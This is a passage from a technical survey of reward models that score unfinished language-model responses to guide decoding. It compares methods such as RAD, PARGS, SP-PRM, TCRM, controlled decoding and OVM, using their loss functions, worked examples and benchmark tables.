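| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of these models are close to useless halfway through a response. Half a response contains enough information to do much better. The largest Qwen3 model reaches 88.9% at the middle token once Nikulkov trains its earlier outputs as well. Accuracy was also low across datasets when he trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on three preference datasets and tested each version on all three, staying between 48.9% and 53.8% at the middle token.

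The scores also change sharply from one token to the next. For the Llama model, the average squared change is 9.18, or a typical change of about 3 points. Between two complete responses, a 3-point gap would mean 95% confidence that one is better. This noise is a problem for ARGS, which adds such a score to every token's log-probability, although some of it may cancel because ARGS compares candidates at the same position.

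### Do shared weights rescue the scores?

A defender of unmodified reward models can object that the theorem's proof treats each text's score as a separate entry in a table, which one can change without affecting the others. A real reward model is a single network that uses the same weights for every input. To give arbitrary scores to prefixes while ranking complete responses well, it would have to score similar texts very differently, and nothing in ordinary training encourages that.

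Training also covers some texts that look like prefixes. "Rome" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of Italy, and it is the beginning of "Rome, also known as the Eternal City". The complete answer and the prefix differ only in the end marker, so what the reward model learns about the short answer should affect its score for the opening of the long one. Developers also start from a pretrained language model, which already represents a good deal about how a text is likely to continue.

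This reply is right that the theorem does not show that bad prefix scores are common, only that the loss allows them. How much the shared weights help has to be tested, though, and in Nikulkov's tests they help very little. Accuracy at the middle token is clearly above chance only for the two largest models, and even for them it is about 60%, compared with about 93% at the end. AdaSearch is better evidence for the reply, because its results would be hard to explain if the scores of early blocks were arbitrary.

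### Why the findings disagree

The tests differ in what they compare and in how the reward model reads the prefix, and either difference might explain the conflict.

| Test | What it compares | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Two responses to one prompt, at the middle token | Decoder-only | 48% to 60% correct |
| Rashid and colleagues | Two summaries of one post, cut short | DeBERTa | 43% to 50% agreement with people |
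| Li and colleagues | Replies from preference pairs, at segment ends | Decoder-only | Close to accuracy on complete responses |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | Partial and final scores over 50 prompts | DeBERTa | Correlation rises with each block |

The second row reports a small experiment in which Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, left a quarter whole and cut the rest at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs and on half or fewer of the cut ones. With about ten pairs at each length, 50% agreement is compatible with a true rate from roughly 20% to 80%, so this result is weak evidence.

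**Comparing across prompts.** A correlation between partial and final scores that pools prompts can be high even when partial scores don't help a search, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose two partial responses to a hostile prompt score 3.0 and 3.2 and finish at 3.5 and 3.1, while two partial responses to a friendly prompt score 7.0 and 7.2 and finish at 7.6 and 7.2. The correlation across all four is 0.99, but the partial scores put the two responses to each prompt in the wrong order. A high pooled correlation is therefore compatible with Nikulkov's near-chance accuracy, and pooling may explain some of the reported correlations. It cannot explain why AdaSearch wins more often when it selects early, because that selection takes place within a prompt. It also doesn't explain the accuracy that Li and colleagues found on preference pairs, if those pairs share a prompt,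 as they do in HH-RLHF.

**Reading the prefix as a whole input.** In a decoder-only model, as Nikulkov explains, each output depends only on the tokens up to that point. A prefix entered by itself, as in a search, therefore gets the same score at its last token as it does within a run over the complete response, so his result is not an artefact of reading an intermediate output from such a run. The score changes only if the program adds something after the prefix, such as an end marker. It then comes from the position that training covered, although the text before it is still incomplete.

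DeBERTa reads the whole input in both directions and takes its score from a special token at the start, so even a prefix's score comes from a trained output. It can still mistake a prefix for a cut-off answer. The trained output may well explain why AdaSearch gets useful scores from a small, old model while much larger decoder-only models fail at the middle token.

It is less likely to explain the results for CARDS, which used decoder-only reward models. Li and colleagues note that a generator and a reward model with the same vocabulary usually exchange tokens directly. Unless the program also adds an end marker, this amounts to reading an intermediate output. On HH-RLHF, which Li and colleagues used, Nikulkov's Llama model reached 53.3% at the middle token and 72.2% at the end. The position of the cut is a third difference and seems a more promising explanation. CARDS cuts where a phrase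 has ended, while the middle token of a response usually lies inside one. Many complete responses end with a full stop, so the model's state after a full stop may resemble states covered in training. The good results with segments that end at full stops fit this explanation, but they measure the quality of the final text, not the accuracy of the scores.

### An experiment that would decide

A test that varied these factors separately could settle the matter. One generator would write eight responses to each of 100 prompts. Every response would be cut at its middle token, at the nearest sentence end and at the nearest point of high entropy. The same decoder-only reward model would score each prefix twice, once as it stands and once with an end marker added, and a DeBERTa model would also score it.

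As ground truth, we can estimate each prefix's value by sampling 32 completions from it with the same generator, scoring them as complete responses and averaging the scores. This takes 76,800 completions in total, a modest amount of compute for a small generator. We can then count how often each method ranks two prefixes of the same prompt in the order of their estimated values, leaving out pairs whose values are too close to tell apart. We would report the correlation across prompts separately.

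If where the text is cut matters most, accuracy should rise at sentence ends with or without the end marker. If untrained outputs are the main cause, adding the marker should help even in the middle of a phrase. If the favourable correlations come from pooling across prompts, they should stay high while accuracy within prompts stays near 50%.

AdaSearch needs its own control, which could shuffle the reward model's scores among the candidates in every block except the last. The search would then do the same amount of sampling and still choose its final block with real scores, but its earlier choices would be random. Any advantage from using real scores throughout would have to come from information in the prefix scores.

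## Training on prefixes of responses already labelled

A reward model can give prefixes arbitrary scores because its loss includes only complete responses, so the most direct remedy is to include prefixes in the loss. A labelled response of 200 tokens contains 199 shorter prefixes, and a developer can train on all of them without paying an annotator or generating new text. But the label describes the whole response, so the developer needs a justification for applying it to only the first ten words.

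### RAD: squared error at every token

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, start from texts with a numerical label R between 0 and 1 for some attribute, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. Their reward model reads from left to right and makes a prediction f(s_t) after each token, where s_t is the prefix that ends at token t. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = (1/S) · Σ t · (f(s_t) − R)², summed over t = 1 to T, where S = 1 + 2 + … + T.

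Every prediction thus has the label of the whole text as its target. The model can't meet that target exactly, because texts with the same opening can have different labels. Suppose four training texts begin with the prefix s, three with R = 1 and one with R = 0. The model has read only s, so it must make one prediction f for all four. Their average squared error is 0.75(1 − f)² + 0.25f², which is smallest at f = 0.75, the average label. In general

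E[ (R − f)² | s ] = Var(R | s) + (E[R | s] − f)².

The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f equals E[R | s], the expected label given the prefix. This is the formula for the value function V(s), except that the average is over the texts in the dataset rather than the texts a particular generator would write.

RAD's weights distort the average slightly, because dividing by S gives short texts more influence. S is 55 for a text of 10 tokens and 820 for one of 40, so at a shared prefix the short text counts about fifteen times as much. If insults tend to be short, the model will overestimate the toxicity of their openings. The factor t doesn't add to the distortion, since it is the same for every text that shares the prefix.

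During generation, RAD works much like ARGS, adding a weighted reward to the scores of the k most likely tokens. Because the reward model processes text from left to right, it can reuse its earlier computations and process only the new token. With GPT-2 Small as the reward model and 20 candidates per token, RAD adds about 3% to the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B, but multiplies the computation needed for GPT-2 Large by 3.4.

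In 2023, Deng and Raffel had GPT-2 Large generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Without guidance, 25.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. RAD with a moderate weight cut this to 1.4%, while perplexity (lower means more fluent) rose from 11.3 to 13.1. The same weight had a weaker effect on LLaMA 65B, cutting the rate from 21.5% to 10.8%, perhaps because LLaMA and the reward model split text into different tokens. The results show that a reward model trained this way can steer generation, but the baselines don't include the same model trained only on complete texts, so the benefit of the prefix loss itself is unknown.

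### PARGS: prefixes that inherit a preference

Rashid and colleagues carry the idea over to preference data, where labels say only which of two responses is better. Their method, PARGS, cuts both responses to the same length i and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to what remains:

L_i = −log σ( r(s⁺_i) − r(s⁻_i) ),

where s⁺_i is the prefix of the preferred response and s⁻_i that of the rejected one. If one response is shorter, they pad it to the length of the other. To limit the cost they train on a random subset of the possible lengths.

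They concede that annotators would struggle to compare fragments, so they treat s⁺_i only as the opening of a response that went on to win. Their justification is a lemma about what the model learns from many such pairs. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model,

σ( r(s₁) − r(s₂) ) = P( y₁ beats y₂ | s₁, s₂ ).

The left side is the model's predicted probability that the first prefix wins. The right side is how often responses that begin with s₁ beat responses that begin with s₂ in the data. If they win 70% of the time, the loss is smallest when the first prefix scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the second. Individual labels are noisy, but the model learns from their proportions how strongly an opening predicts the result. Where both responses begin identically, the two scores cancel, so the pair provides no training signal until the texts diverge.

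The lemma needs one more condition. Suppose responses that begin with A always have a true score of 0, those that begin with C always score 1, and those that begin with B score −2 or 2 with equal probability. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A to B half the time, so the network can match this only by giving A and B equal scores. They prefer C to A 73% of the time, so equal scores for A and B would imply that they also prefer C to B 73% of the time, but the actual figure is 61%. No three scores can match all three frequencies, however flexible the network, so training produces scores that fit them only approximately.

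The same example shows that a PARGS score is not an expected reward. The average scores of B and C differ by 1, but a 61% win rate corresponds to a difference of only 0.45. Uncertainty about how a response will continue moves the win rate towards 50%, even when it leaves the average score unchanged.

### A ratio of two policies

Rashid and colleagues also ask how text from PARGS relates to text from a generator that has gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. With the usual penalty for straying from the original generator π, the ideal result of that training is

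π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( w · r(x, y) ),

where w sets how strongly the reward counts. To write one token at a time from π*, a program would need the ratio π*(sa)/π*(s), in which each term adds up the probabilities of every complete response that begins with that prefix. The number of such responses grows exponentially with length.

PARGS avoids the sum by choosing the next token with probability proportional to π(a | s) · exp(w · r(sa)). The proof shows that this equals, up to a constant, π*_i(sa)/π*_(i−1)(s), where π*_i is the ideal policy if responses stopped after i tokens. The numerator and denominator come from different policies, one trained for texts of length i and the other for texts one token shorter, so no single policy of this kind determines the whole response.

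For example, suppose the generator chooses tokens a and b equally often, and w = 1. Responses that start with a always score 1, while those that start with b score 0 or 2 with equal chance. The ideal policy for complete responses weights a by e¹ = 2.72 and b by (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.19, so it writes b 61% of the time. Responses that start with a beat those that start with b half the time, so PARGS gives the two tokens equal scores and writes b 50% of the time.

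Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these policies is better than the others, since they just correspond to different lengths. That is hard to accept because readers only see complete responses. Their other defence, that the exact calculation is intractable, is much stronger.

### How much PARGS gained

The experiments date from 2024 and use small models, with 100 samples per task. The table gives the average score from a separate reward model for complete responses. Controlled decoding is a rival method that trains a value function on the generator's own completions.

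| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | General instructions, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, taking the top token | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |

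PARGS has its clearest win on summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Its average of 2.36 is close to the 2.41 that the generator reached after retraining with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS's summaries to those of ARGS in 73% of comparisons. Part of the lead over ARGS comes from sampling, because ARGS always takes the top token. When PARGS does the same, its lead shrinks from 0.79 to 0.49. On dialogue, the top-token version has no lead over ARGS, and the sampling version was significantly better only than plain sampling.

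The number of prefixes matters too. When the set of prefix pairs was as large as the original dataset, PARGS averaged 1.64 on the summaries, hardly more than ARGS. With 1.5 times as many pairs, the average rose to 2.32, and adding more brought no clear gain.

In the table, controlled decoding did worse than an unmodified reward model, even though controlled decoding is trained towards a well-defined quantity and the reward model's prefix scores could in principle be anything. On the summaries the gap was large, 0.32 against 1.57. This shows that a sound training target doesn't guarantee better text. It is weak evidence about value functions in general, because it comes from one implementation, run on a small generator by a competing method's developers.

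### SP-PRM: filtering the inherited labels

A preferred response can begin badly and recover, so its opening may be worse than that of the rejected response. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how often this happens in the HH-RLHF dialogues, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to approximate human judgements of the fragments. The label given to the full responses matched these judgements less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50.

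This is weaker evidence against inherited labels than it looks. A judge comparing two fragments assesses the text already written, while the label reflects what came later, which is the information a forecast needs. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses a more relevant test. It cuts 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback at various points, has two language models write several completions of each prefix, and takes the expected quality of those completions as the quality of the prefix. The paper argues that responses gain most of their reward early and that later tokens change the difference between them much less. If so, inherited labels are least reliable near the beginning, where a good choice also helps a search most.

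Xie and colleagues want a prefix score to satisfy two conditions. Score consistency requires that if one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Preference consistency requires that prefix scores agree with human judgements of the prefixes. They prove that under score consistency, a search that always takes the highest-scoring continuation finds the best response.

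Taken literally, score consistency is too strict. In the 17 × 24 example, a response can reach 408 after writing "68", or after writing "64" and then correcting it. Both responses score 1, so the condition requires the prefixes ending in "68" and "64" to score at least as high as each other. The prefixes must therefore tie, which gives the search no basis for choosing "68". The proof doesn't account for such ties, which arise wherever the good and bad completions of two openings overlap.

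Their method, SP-PRM, approximates both conditions. It cuts each pair of responses at a few random lengths and trains with the same Bradley-Terry loss as PARGS, but a second, usually larger reward model scores both prefixes first. If this reference model disagrees with the inherited label, SP-PRM drops the pair. Otherwise it weights the pair by 1/H, where

p = σ( |gap between the two reference scores| ) and H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

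H is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference, so agreement counts for more when the model is confident. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.4, and a gap of 3 gives 5.2.

The filter improved results in their tests. With Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, they compared an unmodified reward model, a model trained on inherited labels without the filter, and the full method. The percentages are how often GPT-4 judged that the guided text beat or tied with unguided text.

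| Search | Unmodified reward model | Inherited labels only | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, token by token | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Beam search over chunks | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| CARDS | 65.7% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| Best of 64 complete responses | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

In the middle column, training on inherited labels alone did worse than leaving the reward model unmodified, which is a problem for PARGS. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ARGS with an unmodified reward model lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter generator from 61.5% to 55.0%, and SP-PRM brought it back only to 61.0%. Beam search did better than the unguided generator even with the unmodified reward model, and SP-PRM raised its accuracy further, from 63.5% to 66.0% searching token by token and from 65.5% to 68.0% searching by chunks.

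The reason for these gains is not entirely clear. SP-PRM keeps or drops a pair depending on how the reference model ranks the two prefixes. If that model ranks opening A above opening B, A wins every remaining comparison between them, even if A's responses win only 60% of the time in the data. This filtering removes the frequencies in the PARGS lemma, and with enough data the trained model would copy the reference model's ranking. On HH-RLHF the reference model had 7 billion parameters and the trained one 2 billion, so the small model may have gained mainly by imitating a larger one. Steering with the reference model directly, or training on its rankings without any inherited labels, would test this. Score consistency improved only modestly. At 50 tokens, unmodified models ranked the preferred response's prefix higher about 60% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best model after training.

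### TCRM: two extra terms in the loss

Nikulkov leaves the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses alone and adds terms that tie the earlier scores to the final one. He calls the method Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, or TCRM. For each response of T tokens it adds

look-ahead: Σ ( r(s_t) − sg(r(s_T)) )²

smoothness: Σ ( r(s_t) − sg(r(s_(t+1))) )²

with weights of 0.01 and 0.1. Both sums run over the tokens before the last. The notation sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the enclosed score as a fixed target and adjusts only the other score.

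Suppose a response receives scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and finally 1.0. The look-ahead term pulls each of the first three scores towards 1.0. The smoothness term pulls 0.2 towards 0.9, 0.9 towards 0.6, and 0.6 towards 1.0.

Reinforcement learning has long used these two kinds of target to train value functions. Monte Carlo methods use the final reward as the target for every earlier state, as the look-ahead term does. By the same argument as for RAD, the prediction that minimises the squared error for a prefix is the average final score of responses that begin with it. Preference data contain no absolute reward, so the model's own score for the complete response replaces the final reward.

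A temporal-difference method uses the estimate at the next state instead of the final score, as the smoothness term does. Its lemma works backwards from the end. For the last prefix before the end, the model learns the average final score. For the prefix before that, it learns the average of those averages, which is also the average final score, and so on back to the first token. If a prefix leads with equal chance to longer prefixes worth 1 and 0.5, its target averages 0.75. Monte Carlo targets are noisy because much can happen between the prefix and the end. Temporal-difference targets vary less but carry over any error in the estimate at the next state.

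This argument holds only if the smoothness term uses the stop-gradient. If training could move both scores in each difference, the best score at a token would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so it would depend partly on earlier predictions instead of only on what is likely to follow.

### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov compared TCRM with ordinary reward models and with two other ways of getting token-level scores from the same preference data. TC-λ smooths scores over time with a related temporal-difference target. Implicit process rewards derive token scores from a language model's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranks correctly.

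| Base model | TCRM, final token | TCRM, middle token | Middle-token gain over an ordinary model | TC-λ, middle token | Implicit rewards, middle token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.2 | 63.5 | +15.5 | 52.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 57.6 | +5.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 | 78.1 | +27.7 | 64.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.4 | 74.3 | +22.3 | 62.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.6 | 88.7 | +28.6 | 86.3 | 79.7 |
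| Qwen3 32B | 93.6 | 88.9 | +28.8 | not tested | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 84.7 | +33.6 | 71.7 | 79.8 |

Accuracy on complete responses stays within 0.6 points of an ordinary reward model's at every model size. The gains at the middle token are large for models with 4 billion parameters or more, but the 1.7B model reaches only 57.6%. Implicit rewards do better at the middle token on the small models, but their accuracy on complete responses is 6 to 11 points lower at every size.

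Size may not explain the whole trend. The two largest Qwen3 models used half the batch size of the others, so they received twice as many updates in their single pass through the data. The jump from 74.3% to 88.7% between 8B and 14B coincides with that change. Ordinary models also improve at the middle token between these two sizes, from 52.0% to 60.1%.

The extra terms have to stay small. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with one term at a time and varied its weight.

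| Weight | Smoothness only, final / middle | Look-ahead only, final / middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 / 53.4 | 92.6 / 53.4 |
| 0.01 | 92.4 / 55.3 | 92.7 / 77.9 |
| 0.03 | 92.4 / 56.1 | 92.0 / 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 92.4 / 61.1 | 88.3 / 66.8 |
| 1 | 91.9 / 75.5 | 72.8 / 68.4 |
| 10 | 87.3 / 76.7 | not tested |

A model can satisfy either term perfectly by giving the same score at every position of a response, and the simplest way to do that is to give every response the same score. A heavy weight pushes the model towards this. With a look-ahead weight of 1, the average squared distance between intermediate and final scores falls from 11.4 to 0.23, but final accuracy also falls by almost 20 points. At the small weights Nikulkov chose, training with both terms gives 84.7% accuracy at the middle token, higher than either term alone gives at any weight he tried with the stop-gradient in place.

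He reports that removing the stop-gradient from the look-ahead term damages final accuracy faster, but his figures show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy is 90.8% without the stop-gradient and 88.3% with it, and the middle-token figures are 81.3% and 66.8%. Either the two tables have swapped captions or the look-ahead term works better without the stop-gradient.

### Are the scores really expectations?

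Nikulkov gives an example in which the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. An ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout. TCRM's score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be right. In another response, which is correct but continues past the requested ten numbers, the score falls at the eleventh. A forecast of the final score should behave this way, because an isolated error lowers that score less than an error that ruins the rest of the response.

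He also tested the property statistically. If a prefix's score is the conditional expectation of the final score, the difference between the two should average zero and should not correlate with the prefix's score. He found that early scores are too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. This doesn't count against TCRM, because even a perfect forecast would show the same pattern. For example, the correct forecast for heads on a fair coin toss is 0.5, which is too low for every toss that lands heads.

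The correlation between the error and the current score is better evidence of a flaw. It is positive, so prefixes that already score above average tend to finish higher still. The scores stay too close to the average, and Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't make full use of the text so far. He grouped responses by their label, which should make the correlation negative even for a perfect forecast, so a positive correlation is stronger evidence of a flaw. The forecasts improve as prefixes get longer, though the score often still jumps sharply at the end marker.

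Some of this imprecision is unavoidable. The proofs for all these losses average over many responses that share a prefix, but in a dataset of 80,000 pairs almost every prefix longer than a sentence or so occurs only once. The squared error on such a prefix is smallest when the model predicts the one score that followed it. The model approximates an average only by treating similar prefixes alike, and how well it does that depends on the network and the data, not on the loss.

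### TCRM as a critic

PPO normally estimates advantages with a critic, a value function trained alongside the generator. The critic is usually another large network, and when it starts from an ordinary reward model it needs 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. A TCRM model already scores prefixes, so Nikulkov used one model both to reward complete responses and to act as the critic. He trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way.

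| Measure | Ordinary PPO | TCRM critic, frozen | TCRM critic with a small trainable add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU | 75.1 GB | 54.8 GB (−27%) | 54.9 GB (−27%) |
| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 54.1 s (−19%) | 67.7 s (+2%) |

The frozen version saves memory and time, and a separate reward model gave its generator comparable scores. The direct comparison of text quality used the version with the add-on. Gemini 3 Pro judged responses to 1,000 prompts. It preferred that version in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO in 34.3%, a difference well within chance. The method therefore reduces the resources needed for training but does not measurably improve the text.

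This experiment is also an easy test of the prefix scores. Nikulkov's settings make each token's advantage equal to the final reward minus the value before the token. The value is then only a baseline, and its errors don't change the average update, so even a mediocre critic can do well. Estimating advantages from the difference between successive values would be a harder test.

### Whose continuations the labels describe

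All four methods learn from continuations that didn't come from the generator being scored. Rashid and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the same reward model can guide a new generator without retraining. Nikulkov's tests across three preference datasets offer some reassurance, because TCRM's accuracy on unfamiliar data falls about as much at the middle token as at the end. But a model trained on UltraFeedback ranks 76.1% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly at the middle token and only 54.5% of HH-RLHF pairs. These tests use responses already in the datasets, so they don't measure how well the scores predict what a new generator would write next.

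The mismatch can make guidance harmful even when the data are plentiful and the labels correct. Suppose a strong and a weak model wrote the training responses. An ambitious opening leads to success 90% of the time when the strong model continues it and 30% when the weak one does. The strong model wrote 80% of the responses with this opening, so the opening's learned value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A plainer opening succeeds 90% of the time for the strong model and 40% for the weak one, but the weak model wrote 90% of the responses with it, so its learned value is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. A search that uses these values to guide the weak model will choose the ambitious opening and lower the model's chance of success from 40% to 30%. More labelled responses from the same mix of models would not fix this, because they would only estimate the same averages more precisely.

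## Training on the generator's own continuations

In the last example, the learned values misled the weak model because a stronger model had written most of the continuations of the ambitious opening. A remedy is to have the generator write the continuations itself. The average result after each opening is then V for that generator, which a developer can estimate by sampling responses and recording their results.

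Cobbe and colleagues did much of this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), but their aim was to train a model, which they called a verifier, to pick the best of many complete solutions to GSM8K problems. They labelled every token according to whether the solution's final answer was correct, so the verifier also learned, as a by-product, to predict the outcome of unfinished solutions. Yu, Gao and Wang, in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), describe the repeated labels as a way to make training more robust.

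### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use such predictions to steer a generator as it writes. The generator stays frozen, and a second model, the prefix scorer, learns V for that generator. At each position the method looks for new next-token probabilities p that maximise

λ · ( Σ p(a) V(sa) − V(s) ) − KL(p ‖ π), summed over all tokens a.

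The bracket is the average advantage of a token drawn from p. KL(p ‖ π), the KL divergence, measures how far p has moved from the generator's own probabilities π, and λ sets how much reward is worth a given move. The best choice is

p(a) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( λ V(sa) ).

This is the ARGS rule with a value in place of the reward model's output. The weaker generator from the ARGS example writes the correct "68" only 40% of the time. If the values after "68" and "64" are 1 and 0, guidance with λ = 1.5 raises that probability to 75%.

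V is defined as if the unguided generator takes over after the next token, but in practice the guidance continues. The formula is therefore optimal for one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete responses.

Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways of training the scorer. The simpler one comes from FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021). The generator writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and that reward becomes the target at every token. The loss is RAD's squared error without the weights, but the scorer now learns the average reward over this generator's own continuations. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would use if the true values were known.

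Their own method, CD-Q, builds each target from the scorer's predictions one token later:

target(s) = Σ π(a | s) V(sa), summed over all tokens a.

Once the response has ended, the target is the actual reward. Like TCRM's smoothness term, this is a temporal-difference method with a stop-gradient on the target. But it averages over every token the generator might write next, while TCRM uses only the token in the data.

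Suppose a generator writes "68" nine times in ten and "64" otherwise, and the scorer currently predicts 0.8 after "68" and 0.3 after "64". CD-Q's target for the prefix before the token is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, whichever token the training text contains. FUDGE's target is 1 or 0, depending on how the sampled response ended, and averages to the true value of 0.9. This is the usual choice between temporal-difference targets (CD-Q) and Monte Carlo targets (FUDGE). CD-Q can also learn from responses that other models wrote, because its target is computed from the generator's probabilities, but training needs those probabilities for every prefix.

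### Guiding by token or by block

A program can apply the formula at every token, calling the scorer once per token. It can also work in blocks, sampling K continuations of M tokens, keeping the one with the highest score and repeating. Mudgal and colleagues tested both methods in 2023 with a small version of PaLM 2 as the generator.

Their first reward was the length of the response, which a program can measure without error. Block-wise CD-Q with 6 candidates per block reached about the same length as best-of-N with 50 complete responses, at a similar KL divergence. The bound they use for the divergence helps explain how so few candidates can be enough. One choice among K candidates adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K to the divergence, which is 2.9 for K = 50 and 0.96 for K = 6, so three successive choices among 6 can add about as much as one choice among 50.

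The results were less favourable for helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-wise guidance did little, and block-wise guidance helped substantially but did not match best-of-N. The lower accuracy of the scorers used for guidance may explain this. On unseen pairs of complete replies, the original reward model, which best-of-N uses, matched people's preferences 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for the FUDGE scorer. Longer blocks generally gave better results, up to the longest tested, 32 tokens.

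### OVM: from outcome labels to a beam search

Yu and colleagues asked what a model trained on the labels of Cobbe and colleagues learns about an unfinished solution. Their derivation is the same averaging argument as for RAD. If n of the sampled solutions begin with the prefix s and c of them reach the right answer, the prediction that minimizes the squared error is c/n. When the generator wrote all n solutions, c/n estimates its probability of success from s. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model trained to predict the outcome at every position is a reward model for complete solutions and a value model for partial ones.

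The derivation assumes that the model can fit every prefix separately, and the precision of c/n depends on how many solutions begin with that prefix. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, but many prefixes past the first step or two probably still occur only once, as in the preference datasets.

The trained model, called OVM, then guides a beam search over steps, each ending at a line break. With 20 samples and a beam of 5, for example, the search keeps the 5 highest-valued candidates in each round and samples 4 next steps for each, giving 20 new candidates. It returns the complete solution with the highest value.

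The table compares this search with two ways of using the same number of complete solutions. When the generators produced a single solution by taking the most likely token at each step, Llama2-7B reached 38.6% and Mistral-7B reached 58.4%.

| Method on GSM8K | Llama2-7B, 20 samples | Llama2-7B, 100 samples | Mistral-7B, 20 samples | Mistral-7B, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 53.3% | 57.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
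| Complete solutions ranked by OVM | 65.5% | 71.9% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| Beam search guided by OVM | 69.0% | 73.8% | 82.6% | 84.7% |

The last two rows use the same trained model, so the difference between them is the gain from scoring prefixes. This gain ranges from 3.5 points to zero and shrinks as the number of samples grows. These figures may slightly overstate it, because Yu and colleagues report the best result across several beam sizes. Most of OVM's benefit on GSM8K comes from ranking complete solutions.

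Prefix scores matter more in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With 20 samples, search raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.7%. A step in this game can also be sound yet make success impossible. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 1 + 1 = 2 is correct arithmetic, but 2, 4 and 6 cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues trained a comparison model on whether each step was legal and correctly calculated. When the search kept only the top path out of 20, accuracy was 6.0% with this model and 76.7% with OVM. On GSM8K the two kinds of model performed about equally, because logically correct steps there are nearly always helpful.

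### Value-Guided Search on long reasoning

GSM8K solutions average about 4.5 steps, but recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Their output often has hundreds of line breaks, and a new line doesn't reliably mark a new step. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a value model without dividing the text into steps.

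For each competition-style problem, they sampled 14 reasoning traces from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model complete it from each point, which gave 56 labelled completions per problem. They then dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 failed. The final dataset has 2.5 million completions for 45,000 problems.

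The problem of the ambitious opening is solved if several models write the openings but only one writes the continuations. The strong model can still contribute the opening, but the label depends on how the weak model's continuation turns out. In that example, the learned value would be 0.3, the weak model's true chance, instead of 0.78.

The value model also has 1.5 billion parameters. It predicts whether a response will reach a correct answer, reach a wrong answer or run past the length limit. The value is the probability it gives to a correct answer. Training applies the outcome label to every token of the completion but not to the opening, because another model may have written some of the text after an opening token.

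The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. After each block, it keeps the half of its candidates with the highest values and samples two continuations of each. With larger budgets, Wang and colleagues split the samples among several independent searches to keep the candidates varied. At the end, the values of the responses that give the same answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. Running the value model adds well under 1% to the compute used for generation, because it scores only the ends of blocks and complete responses.

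They tested the method on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. With 256 samples per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
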